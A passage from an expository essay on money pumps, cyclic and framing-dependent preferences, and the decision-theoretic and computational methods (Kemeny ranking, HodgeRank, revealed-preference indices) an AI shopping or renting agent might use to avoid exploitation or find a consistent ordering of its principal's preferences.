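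The pump worked in all four experiments, but in three of them reversals soon became rare. In one, 33% of choices showed a reversal at the start. That rate halved after three rounds of trading against the participants and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 people. In the fourth, reversals stayed as common as before, though their average cost fell by 39%.

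These results suggest that people learn quickly when the loss is obvious and immediate, but ordinary markets seldom make losses so clear. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that preference reversals did not fade when they ran repeated markets in which nobody pumped the participants. They remark that outside the laboratory, transparent pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks. People probably avoid those tricks more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, than through consistent preferences.

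Shopping records suggest how much money might be at stake. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), studied two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Suppose a household buys one basket when another would have cost $3 less, and later buys that other basket when the first would have cost $2 less. A trader could make $5 by buying each basket when the household buys the other, and selling the household the baskets it chose at the prices it paid. Of the 494 households, 396 were inconsistent in this way or through a longer chain of purchases. A trader could typically have extracted about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. No such trader existed, however, and errors in the recorded prices could account for the inconsistencies.

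Competition may partly explain why money pumps are rare. If a rival broker also had flats to offer, it could undercut the €99 fee, and fees would fall towards the cost of arranging a swap. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a similar result for consumers whose preferences may be inconsistent over time. A monopolist could exploit them, but in a competitive market nobody takes part in a series of trades that leaves them strictly worse off. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. The tenant's case differs because the preferences form a cycle at a single moment and one broker controls every flat.

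### What changes when software does the trading

The experiments on preference reversals tested people, and tests of AI shopping agents are more recent. The claims below about software therefore rest on argument rather than experiment.

Software could make a pump faster and cheaper to run. A tenant who had to visit an office for each swap would tire of it after one round. An agent that answered one offer a second would complete 20 rounds in a minute and lose €11,940, unless it had a spending limit. The broker could also use a program to discover the tenant's limits through trial offers, at almost no cost. If many people used copies of one agent, a scheme that worked on one copy might work on the others.

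An agent may also lack the habits that protect people. Someone who ignores unsolicited offers avoids the money pump, but an agent whose job is to consider offers has to look at them. People in the experiments stopped losing money after a few rounds because they remembered the earlier ones. An agent that starts every session without a record would lose money the same way every time. But software can keep a perfect record, and an agent with one would need very little code to detect that it had paid €597 for a flat it already had.

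The traveller is probably at greater risk than the tenant, because stable cycles are rare, framing effects are common, and a website can change its wording for each visitor. The seller does not need to buy the policy back. In a single sale at €59, the traveller already pays €19 more than the cover is worth to them under the other description, and the agent's records would show no cycle of trades.

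## Can the agent avoid exploitation without changing the preferences it serves?

The broker's scheme works because the agent forgets what it held earlier and never commits to anything. Both faults are easy to fix in software. The agent could remember its trades, keep to a plan or refuse to deal, without changing the tenant's three preferences.

But no such method lets the agent act on all three preferences every time. An agent that does so trades its way back to the option it started with, so a safe agent must refuse at least one swap.

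### Rules that use memory

Suppose the agent never takes back a flat it has given up. Starting with A, it pays €99 for C and €199 for B, then refuses to pay €299 for A. The tenant has B and is €298 poorer.

The loop has ended, but A is worth €300 more to the tenant than B, so the tenant is €598 worse off than if no trades had been made. One full round of the pump would have cost €597, which is €1 less. The rule saves the tenant money only from the second round on, when an agent without it would lose another €597 each round.

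Looking ahead helps if the broker gives up after one refusal. The agent can see that accepting C would lead to B for €298, so it keeps A. But the agent still ends up with B for €298 against Rabinowicz's persistent broker, who repeats any offer the agent refuses.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a different rule in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023): never choose an option that is strictly less preferred than one you have already turned down. He designed it for people with missing preferences, such as the tenant who cannot compare A and B even when one comes with a €10 fee. That tenant's agent may swap A for B, but it will then refuse to pay €10 to swap back, because it has already turned down A without the fee. Refusing doesn't violate the tenant's preferences, since the tenant doesn't prefer A with the fee to B.

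Thornley compares this with John Wentworth's rule of accepting only swaps that bring something strictly better. Wentworth's rule also avoids the €10 loss, but it can miss a gain. If the broker offered B for A, and then A plus €10 for B, the agent would refuse the first swap and never reach the second.

With a cycle, Thornley's rule can forbid every option the agent has. The agent pays €99 for C, turning down A, which was free. It then refuses B, which would bring the total to €298, because the tenant would much rather have A for free. So far this is a good result, as the tenant prefers C for €99 to the starting position. But if the broker offers B again, the rule forbids keeping C, because the agent has now turned down B for €298, which the tenant prefers to C for €99. It still forbids taking B, too. Thornley's proof that the rule never makes an agent act against a preference assumes that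 strict preferences are transitive, and the tenant's are not.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when departing from it later looks better. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a standard test case.

In Quinn's example, a person wears an electric device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating pain). Once a week the person can try every setting, but must then return to the current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns $10,000 and is permanent. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so the person always prefers to move up and take the money. Yet the person would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million. Someone who follows these preferences week by week ends up in agony, even though no broker has exploited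 them. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position with food, because one more bite gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to our weight.

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and stopping there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes two defences of sticking to such a plan. Michael Bratman argues that planners should consider how they will see matters at the end, and avoid changes of plan that they will regret. McClennen and David Gauthier argue that rational people deliberate in the way that serves them best overall, even if it sometimes rules out the best action at a given moment.

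Defenders of transitivity reply that the self-torturer shouldn't have cyclic preferences. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out their argument. Suppose each step adds the same amount of pain, while each extra $10,000 is worth a little less than the one before. Then at some setting the next step must do more harm than good, even if nobody can feel the difference, and a rational person would not prefer to take it. But if someone starts at that setting and can take only one more step, it seems reasonable to accept $10,000 for a change too small to feel.

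Budolfson also doubts that anyone could choose the stopping point wisely at the start, because trying a setting briefly doesn't reveal what it would be like to live with. Others doubt that a plan is needed. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare the case to surfing the web when you have a memo to write. One more second never does harm, and you only have to stop early enough to write the memo, whether or not you planned when. White (2017) likewise argues that what is rational for the self-torturer does not depend on a plan he has actually adopted.

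The tenant's agent knows every fee in advance and can commit itself more easily than a person can, so it could hold out even against the persistent broker. But resolve doesn't tell it which plan to adopt. It has four to choose from:

- Keep A for nothing.
- Take C for €99 and stop.
- Take B for €298 and stop.
- Go all the way round to A for €597.

Going all the way round is worse than keeping A, because the tenant ends up in the same flat with less money. The other three plans form a cycle. The tenant would rather pay €99 for C than keep A for nothing, by a margin of €1. They would rather pay €298 for B than €99 for C, also by €1. But they would rather keep A for nothing than pay €298 for B, by €598.

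Chrisoula Andreou, whose work Budolfson discusses, offers a way to choose among such plans. People also sort options into categories, such as fantastic and terrible, and the categories can have a clear order even when the options do not. A rational person avoids a bad category if a better one is available, and accepts that they would still prefer another option to the one they chose. The tenant might regard spending up to €100 on swaps as acceptable and spending €298 as a waste. The agent could then keep A or stop at C, though only the tenant can supply those categories.

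Keeping to a plan can also change the preferences. In later work, Bratman suggests that a person may be under rational pressure to change a current preference that conflicts with a good plan. An agent that made this change on the tenant's behalf would be repairing the tenant's preferences.

### Refusing every paid swap

An agent that knows about the cycle could refuse all paid swaps among the three flats, keeping A and losing nothing. It would also refuse to pay €597 upfront, because it knows it will turn down the later offers.

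The drawback is that the agent also refuses good offers, so the tenant gets whichever flat the agent reserved first. If an honest landlord offered C in exchange for A and €10, the agent would refuse, although accepting would leave the tenant €90 better off. If the agent had started with B, it would refuse to pay €10 to switch to A, which is worth €300 more to the tenant.

Here is how the rules compare if the agent starts with A, does not look ahead and hears each offer once.

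| Rule | Final flat | Total paid | Preference the agent overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take back a flat | B | €298 | A over B |
| Never choose anything worse than an option already turned down | C | €99 | B over C |
| Refuse every paid swap | A | €0 | C over A |

Each rule breaks the cycle at a different point. An agent that swaps A for C and C for B, but won't swap B for A, behaves just like one whose principal ranks B first, C second and A third. One objection is that the agent therefore seems to have repaired the tenant's preferences without saying so.

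The two agents would behave differently without the broker, however. Suppose a new landlord offers a choice between A and B. An agent that had replaced the tenant's preferences with the ranking B, C, A would take B, while an agent with only a trading rule would take A, as the tenant asked. The trading rule also isn't equivalent to any fixed ranking. If the agent never takes back a flat, it ends up with C after paying €398 when it starts with B, but with A after paying €498 when it starts with C.

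The distinction also affects what the agent can truthfully tell the tenant. It can say that it stopped at B because the swaps were getting expensive, but not that the tenant likes B best. The agent can accept B as a compromise in one deal without treating it as the tenant's preference in the next. If the tenant rents only once, the distinction affects only the explanation.

### What coherence arguments show

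AI safety researchers have long argued about the broader claim that avoiding losses of this kind pushes a capable agent towards having a utility function. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues for it with an example. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three fewer apples than she started with.

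Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. If no fixed set of exchange rates fits a person's trades, rearranging the trades would give them more of some fruit and no less of any other. We can see a person who trades at fixed rates as having a utility function. Yudkowsky extends the argument to uncertain outcomes, where the agent should maximise expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. He holds that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this conclusion.

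Thornley replies that no theorem shows that agents risk following a dominated strategy unless they maximise expected utility. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity. Their theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

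That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions that a critic can reject. Gustafsson, for example, assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. He calls this decision-tree separability, and an agent with a memory rule deliberately violates it.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Oliver Habryka objected that the theorems are plainly about a kind of coherence, whatever one calls them, and that completeness seems reasonable to expect. He asked for a concrete example of a highly capable and useful system without complete preferences. Nuño Sempere suggested a system for which working out a preference for every possible trade would take too many resources. Habryka also doubted that most of the writers Thornley quotes believe that every advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Thornley replied that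 he was targeting the weaker claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situation.

Most of this dispute is about incomplete preferences, and the tenant's preferences are complete. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences does not support cyclic ones. MacIntosh (2010) does defend them in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, arguing that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose based on them.

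For an agent that acts on someone else's behalf, it helps to separate two conclusions:

- **About conduct:** the agent should not make a series of trades that leaves the tenant with the same flat and less money, if it could have foreseen and avoided this.
- **About preferences:** the tenant's preferences should be transitive, and if they are not, the agent should serve a transitive set instead.

The conclusion about how the agent should act assumes little more than that the tenant would rather keep the money. The conclusion about the tenant's preferences requires separability, or something like it, to rule out memory rules and plans. Even then, a money pump would show at most that the tenant is irrational. Someone would still have to argue that the agent may replace the tenant's preferences, and say which preferences should replace them. Yudkowsky himself points out that, with three pizza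 toppings, at least six consistent orderings would avoid the loss, and his argument doesn't favour any one of them.

### Putting history into the outcomes

The tenant's preferences may only look cyclic because the agent has described the options too crudely. Someone who flies to Paris and back has paid to end up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses this case to show that if people can have preferences about whole histories, any behaviour fits some utility function, but it argues that coherence arguments still have some force.

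*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. If we treat "home" and "home, as a coward" as two outcomes, the cycle disappears. Maurice then ranks home first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward.

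The tenant could say something similar. Perhaps the smallest flat, A, feels cramped only after giving up the largest, C. The ranking would then be:

A after giving up B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A after giving up C

Fixed values in euros now fit as well. If C is worth €0, then B is worth €200, A after giving up B is worth €500, and A after giving up C is worth −€100. The two values of A differ by €600, the cycle sum. A tenant who offers this explanation is therefore claiming that A is worth €600 less after giving up C than after giving up B, and the agent can ask whether that is true.

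The problem, as Broome saw, is that anyone can use this method to remove any cycle. If A can always be split into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", the axiom of transitivity rules out nothing. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but likes Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault and hates them when it is Volkswagen. Redescription makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's, and it would do the same for the traveller's.

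Broome's remedy, which Gustafsson also uses, is to count two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally care about the difference. The traveller's two descriptions fail this test. Maurice's distinction may pass, if staying at home really would be cowardly. No rule of consistency can settle which differences justify a preference, so an agent that applied Broome's test would have to judge its principal's reasons.

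James Dreier would leave more of the judgement to the person. He would ask Maurice to imagine a choice he can never face, between mountaineering and staying at home without the cowardice. If Maurice would choose home, his preferences are transitive. Filipović objects that Herb could also give answers that pass the test, so it rules out too little. Filipović suggests giving up redescription and accepting that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others.

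Even if the tenant's explanation is sincere, the agent can't determine from it which flat to rent. When all three are available, taking A means giving up both B and C, and the tenant has never said how much they would value A in that case.

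## How is the nearest consistent ordering found?

Any of the six rankings of the flats would stop the broker's scheme, so an agent that repairs the tenant's preferences needs a reason to pick one. The usual choice is the ranking that changes the tenant's answers least. Which ranking that is depends on how the agent measures change, and each measure suits a different explanation of how the inconsistency arose.

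### Reversing the fewest or the weakest preferences

The simplest measure counts the preferences that a ranking reverses. Rankings that reverse as few as possible are called Slater orders. Another measure, used in the Kemeny method, adds up the strengths of the reversed preferences. John Kemeny introduced this method in 1959 for combining several people's rankings.

| Ranking | Preferences it reverses | Number | Total strength |
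|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | €100 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | €200 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | €300 |
| A, C, B | C over A, B over C | 2 | €300 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 | €400 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | €500 |

Counting how many preferences each ranking contradicts doesn't identify a single nearest ranking, because three rankings tie, each with a different flat on top. When the agent also considers the strength of each preference, the nearest ranking is A, B, C, which gives up only the preference for C over A.

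Finding the nearest consistent ordering is known in computer science as the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each pair of options is represented by an arrow from the better option to the worse one, labeled with the strength of that preference. The problem is to find the set of arrows with the lowest total strength that can be reversed so that no loop remains.

For a group, the Kemeny method looks for the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why this is equivalent to reversing arrows. On each pair, any ranking must disagree with either the majority or the minority. Disagreeing with the majority instead of the minority adds the majority's margin to the total distance, so the best ranking reverses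 the arrows with the smallest sum of margins. Among the three flatmates, every margin is one vote, so the Kemeny method does no better than counting reversed arrows. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B each have a total distance of 4, and the other three have 5.

To solve larger cases, researchers usually write the problem as an integer program, in which every unknown is a whole number. Let x(B,A) be 1 if the ranking puts B above A, and 0 if it doesn't. For the tenant, the program is

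minimise 300·x(B,A) + 200·x(C,B) + 100·x(A,C).

Exactly one of x(A,B) and x(B,A) must be 1, and likewise for the other pairs. There is also a rule against loops. For any three options,

x(B,A) + x(A,C) + x(C,B) ≥ 1,

and the same holds in the opposite direction. If all three terms were 0, the ranking would put A above B, B above C and C above A. At least one term must therefore be 1, and the cheapest is x(A,C), at €100. A list of 100 flats would need 4,950 yes-or-no decisions and 323,400 rules against loops.

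The Kemeny method makes most sense if the tenant has a consistent ranking but sometimes answers wrongly, more often when the preference is weak. If the odds of a wrong answer fall by a factor of about 2.7 for every €100 of strength, the €100 answer has a 27% chance of being wrong and the €300 answer a 5% chance. If the errors are also independent and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the nearest ranking is the most probable, but its probability is only 59%. The next most probable ranking is C, A, B, at 22%. This tenant has confirmed all three answers, so a mistake is a poor explanation for the cycle.

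### How hard the search is

A computer can check all 3.6 million rankings of ten flats, but twenty flats have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Finding the nearest consistent ordering is hard even with very few rankings. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that the problem is hard with four rankings and asked about three. Peters proved in July 2026 that it is also hard with three. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the key construction, and Peters checked the proof by computer with the help of Claude models. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. An agent ranking a long list of flats for three flatmates could face this problem, as could an agent for one tenant who prefers whichever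 of two flats is better on at least two of rent, commute and size.

Madarasi also proved that it is hard to check whether a proposed ranking is a nearest one. An agent might therefore find a nearest ranking without being able to prove to the tenant that it is one.

The problem is easy if more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, because the agent can follow the majorities without running into a cycle. Suppose such majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Fewer than a third of the voters would oppose each preference, so at least one voter would hold all three. That voter's preferences would form a cycle, which is impossible if everyone has a consistent ranking.

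Hardness results describe the worst cases, but many real cases are manageable. Cycles may involve only a few options. If the tenant's list also had ten flats that the tenant ranked consistently, all below A, B and C, the agent would only have to repair the order of the top three. Solvers also run much faster if the agent can settle the order of some pairs in advance, as *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) reports.

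For larger problems, the difficulty depends on the data as well as the size. *Linear Ordering Problem* (Fagiolo, Baioletti and Santucci, 2026) lists which standard test problems researchers have solved with a proof that no better ordering exists. They have solved all 50 problems that use real economic data on 44 to 79 industries, and all 30 in an artificial set with 100 to 250 items, where many entries are zero. They have solved none of the 100 in another artificial set with 100 to 500 items.

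Approximate methods do well on problems where their results can be checked against an exact solution. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) tests several on 83 problems with up to 240 items. The best method found an optimal ranking in 72 of them and came very close in the rest, taking at most 13 seconds. KwikSort, a much simpler method, found an optimal ranking in only four problems. However, an exact method could solve each of the 83 within ten minutes, so approximate methods might do worse on harder problems. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) describes one problem that its exact method could not finish solving in two days.

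### Fitting scores to the strengths

The Kemeny method gives the agent an order but no prices, and an agent that trades needs to know how much to pay. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, look for scores instead. In their method, now known as HodgeRank, each option gets a number, and the differences between the numbers should match the stated strengths as closely as possible. For the tenant, the agent would

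minimise (s(A) − s(B) − 300)² + (s(B) − s(C) − 200)² + (s(C) − s(A) − 100)².

When the person has compared every pair and all comparisons count equally, there is a short way to the answer. Add up the amounts by which an option wins, subtract those by which it loses, and divide by the number of options:

- A: (300 − 100) / 3 = €66.67
- B: (200 − 300) / 3 = −€33.33
- C: (100 − 200) / 3 = −€33.33

Only the differences between the scores matter. B and C are tied, and A is worth €100 more than each of them. The method splits each of the tenant's answers into a part that the scores explain and a remainder.

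| Preference | Stated strength | Part from the scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | €300 | €100 | €200 |
| B over C | €200 | €0 | €200 |
| C over A | €100 | −€100 | €200 |

The remainder is €200 in every row, always in the same direction around the cycle. The remainders add up to €600, which is the cycle sum and the most the broker could take in one round. The parts that come from the scores add up to zero around the cycle, so the broker gains nothing from them.

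HodgeRank and the Kemeny method agree that A is best but disagree about B and C. The Kemeny method keeps B above C because the tenant prefers B to C. HodgeRank's least-squares scores put C above B because B's €300 loss to A outweighs its €200 win over C. The two methods can also disagree about which option is best. If the tenant had preferred B to C by €510 instead of €200, the Kemeny ranking would still be A, B, C, but B would have the highest HodgeRank score, even though the tenant would pay €300 to have A instead of B.

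For votes, HodgeRank reduces to the Borda count, which gives options points for their positions in each voter's ranking. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin that limits how far the Borda and Kemeny orders can differ. The option that the Kemeny method ranks first always has a higher Borda score than the one it ranks last, and the Kemeny method always ranks the option with the highest Borda score above the one with the lowest. The two orders can otherwise differ in any way.

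Least squares suits a tenant who has fixed values in mind but reports each difference with a random error of about the same typical size. That is implausible here, because if the tenant's amounts were typically off by €50, the errors around the circle would typically add up to about €87, and the actual total is €600.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. The tenant's answers total 140,000 squared euros, and the circular part accounts for 120,000 of that, or 86%. When the circular part is this large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative about the person than the circle is. They also say that circles are not always errors.

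On a longer list, the circular part can show which parts of the ranking are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine a large number of gourmets who disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then occur only within each group, so the agent can trust the order of the groups but not the order inside them. If some pairs haven't been compared, there can also be longer cycles that don't show up in any set of three options. Either way, the scores are easy to find by solving a set of linear equations.

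Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the absolute differences between scores and answers instead of their squares. This makes sense if most answers are exactly right and a few are badly wrong. But it doesn't pick out a ranking for the tenant. With their signs included, the differences around the circle add up to €600 whatever the scores are, so the absolute differences can't total less than €600. Some scores for each of the six rankings reach this minimum, as does giving all three flats the same score.

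One of these solutions drops the tenant's weakest preference and keeps the other two answers exactly, so A becomes worth €500 more than C instead of €100 less. The Kemeny method counts this repair as a change of €100, but the tenant's answer changes by €600.

### Working from past choices

Often the agent isn't told how strong each preference is and has only a record of what the principal chose and what else was available. Economists have several ways to measure how inconsistent such a record is. Suppose a shopper with €100 buys one basket of groceries when a better one cost €95. If the budget had been a little more than 5% smaller, the shopper couldn't have afforded the better basket, and the choice would no longer look like a mistake.

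Sydney Afriat's 1973 index is the smallest percentage by which all the budgets must shrink for the inconsistencies to disappear. Hal Varian's 1990 version lets each budget shrink by a different amount and, in one common form, adds up the cuts. In 1985, Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed ignoring the amounts of money and finding the smallest set of choices that must be removed to make the rest consistent.

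Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, write all of these in one form. Each method gives a penalty to every choice that conflicts with a ranking, combines the penalties, and selects the ranking with the lowest result. In their own measure, the swaps index, the penalty is the number of available options that the ranking puts above the chosen one. Choosing the second-best of ten flats has a penalty of 1, and choosing the worst has a penalty of 9.

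With only the tenant's three answers, the swaps index gives the same three-way tie as counting reversals. But suppose the tenant also once saw all three flats together and took B. The ranking B, C, A now conflicts with only one choice, A over B, and is the nearest by both the swaps index and the Houtman–Maks measure. The other two rankings, A, B, C and C, A, B, each conflict with two choices, so they tie on the Houtman–Maks measure. The swaps index places C, A, B further away because B is at the bottom, so taking B from all three counts as 2 swaps instead of 1. With the euro amounts, the Kemeny method gave A, B, C.

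Each measure suits a different kind of mistake. Afriat's index depends only on the largest mistake, measured by price. The Houtman–Maks measure treats all mistakes alike, so it suits a person who is sometimes completely distracted. The swaps index requires weaker assumptions. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it finds a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. This is because any other ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order, and exchanging them never raises the total penalty. Repeating such exchanges leads to the true ranking.

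Their condition holds if people misjudge values at random or occasionally pick the wrong option by accident. It can fail if people overlook good options, or if a seller's wording pushes them towards the worse option every time. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shopping, where the number of possible baskets is unlimited, and find that only some models of imperfect choice meet the corresponding condition.

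The choice of measure affects who looks more irrational. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry (2001), in which 128 people chose among bundles of two goods on 11 occasions. Fifty-eight people were inconsistent, including 74% of the seven-year-olds, 38% of the eleven-year-olds and 35% of the 21-year-olds. The swaps index ranked these 58 almost as the Houtman–Maks measure did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its correlation with Afriat's index was only 0.51. Even the swaps index and the Houtman–Maks measure can disagree about individuals. One participant made two bad choices, which required 5 swaps, and another made three mild ones, which required 3. The first participant is more consistent than the second by the Houtman–Maks measure but less consistent by the swaps index.

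The money pump index of Echenique and colleagues, which gave the grocery figures earlier, measures how much a trader could extract but doesn't produce a ranking. For the tenant it would be €600, which wouldn't help the agent choose a flat. In a comment on that work, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median versions of the index can also be hard to compute. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, nevertheless defend the amount that could be extracted as a useful measure of how far a consumer is from maximising utility.

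### Keeping only part of the preferences

A more cautious agent could give up on a complete ranking and keep only the preferences it has good reason to trust. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule for people whose true preferences are transitive but whose choices contain mistakes. It puts x above y only if x does at least as well as y in comparison with every other option. More exactly, there are two conditions for every option z:

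- If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.

This works well for the thousand cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. Suppose the drinker can taste a difference of 50 grains but not 49. The first two cups taste the same, but the first tastes better than the 51st and the second does not. The rule therefore puts the first cup above the second, and it ranks all thousand cups by sugar in the same way.

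The rule keeps none of the tenant's three preferences. The tenant prefers B to C but does not prefer A to C, so the preference for A over B fails the first condition. The other two preferences fail in the same way. If there were a fourth flat that the tenant liked less than the others, the rule would keep A, B and C above it but would still not determine which of the three the agent should rent.

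In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman explain a person's inconsistent choices as a compromise among conflicting rankings the person holds at once, rather than as a mistake. The tenant could, for example, hold the three flatmates' rankings and decide each comparison by majority vote among them. Many other sets of rankings would give the same choices. Adding any ranking together with its exact reverse adds one vote to each side of every comparison, so the majorities don't change. Since the agent cannot tell which set is right, Green and Hojman calculate only upper and lower limits on how much better or worse off a change would make the person.

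According to Apesteguia and Ballester, this approach leads to another cautious rule, which puts x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the tenant took B when all three flats were on offer, the rule would keep B over C and C over A, and leave A and B unranked. Without that fourth choice, it would reproduce the cycle. The rule is certain to avoid cycles only if the record includes a choice from every possible set of options.

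### When several orderings are equally near

Ties also occur in larger problems. Fagiolo and colleagues report a study of the 50 economic data sets mentioned above, which record how much each industry buys from the others. The aim is to order the industries so that as much of the trade as possible runs in one direction, which is the same problem as Kemeny's. Every data set had more than one optimal order, and 21 had more than 500,000. Some industries' positions varied widely among the optimal orders.

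The number of nearest rankings can grow exponentially with the number of options, according to *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023). The paper also describes a case where the nearest ranking is unique. In this case, the number of voters is odd and the options lie along a line, such as flats along a street. Each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side.

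Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost never happen with the swaps index, in the sense that a tie requires the frequencies of different choices to balance exactly. But exact balance is common in short records, such as the tenant's three answers, each given once.

An agent can find out how much a tie matters. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) gives a way to find two optimal rankings that are as far apart as possible without listing every optimal ranking. If those two differ only near the bottom, the agent can ignore the tie. If the tenant had given no amounts, any two of the three nearest rankings would disagree on two of the three pairs and on which flat is best. The choice of flat would then depend on how the agent broke the tie, which could be as arbitrary as the order in which it listed the flats.

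## How can choices that change with the framing be repaired?

Looking for the nearest consistent ordering helps the agent little with the traveller, because the result depends on how often the traveller has heard each wording. At €50, buying the cover goes against the traveller's answer to the refund wording by €10, and declining it goes against the answer to the loss wording by €10, so the two repairs are equally near. Buying is nearer at lower prices and declining at higher ones, so the method gives the cover a value of €50, the average of the two answers. If the seller had used the loss wording twice and the refund wording once, the average would be €53.33.

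### A choice from a menu under a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of available options and f is the frame. A frame is information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A function c gives the option the person chooses from each pair. For the traveller:

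c({cover, €50}, loss wording) = cover

c({cover, €50}, refund wording) = €50

The agent should store the wording along with each answer. Without it, the agent would know only that the traveller sometimes takes the cover and sometimes keeps the money, and could mistake this for indifference. Suppose, similarly, that a shopper takes the first good-enough item on a list. Over many lists in different orders, the shopper will choose each good-enough item at least once, and so will seem indifferent among them. Yet the shopper may like some of them much more than others, and a helpful agent would move those to the top.

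The agent also has to decide what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. Her identity affects the choice, but it isn't a frame because it is obviously relevant. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the car. The time of the decision and the wording the chooser reads change when someone else decides, so they belong to the act of choosing. By this test, the seller's wording is a frame.

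### Keeping only what holds under every frame

The cautious rule that ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available comes from Bernheim and Rangel, who apply it across all frames. For the traveller, it gives three results:

- Below €40, the traveller buys under both descriptions, so the agent buys.
- Above €60, the traveller declines under both, so the agent declines.
- Between €40 and €60, the descriptions lead to different choices, so the rule gives no verdict.

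They also prove that any rule that gives more verdicts must overrule some choice the person made. To get an answer at €50, an agent must therefore overrule the traveller's choice under one description.

Because it is so cautious, the rule gives no verdict in the cases where the agent needs help. More data makes this problem worse, as Ferreira points out in *Which choices merit deference?*. If the traveller would pay €75 under a third wording, the range without a verdict grows to €40–€75, and no later answer can shrink it.

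The agent still has to do something at €50. If it treats the lack of a verdict as permission to either buy or sell, the seller can still take €18 from it each round. Bernheim and Rangel prove that nobody can money-pump a planner who makes only the changes their rule supports. Such an agent would buy only below €40 and sell only above €60. It would be safe from money pumps, but at €50 the traveller would keep whatever they started with, covered or not.

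Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude some choices as poor guides to what the person wants, so that the method reaches a verdict in more cases. According to Ferreira, they would look for evidence from psychology and neuroscience that the person misused information, wasn't paying attention or forecast naively. If the analyst excludes the loss wording, the most the person would pay is €40, so the agent declines at €50. Excluding the refund wording instead raises that limit to €60, and the agent buys.

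### Trusting the frame in which the person understands the facts

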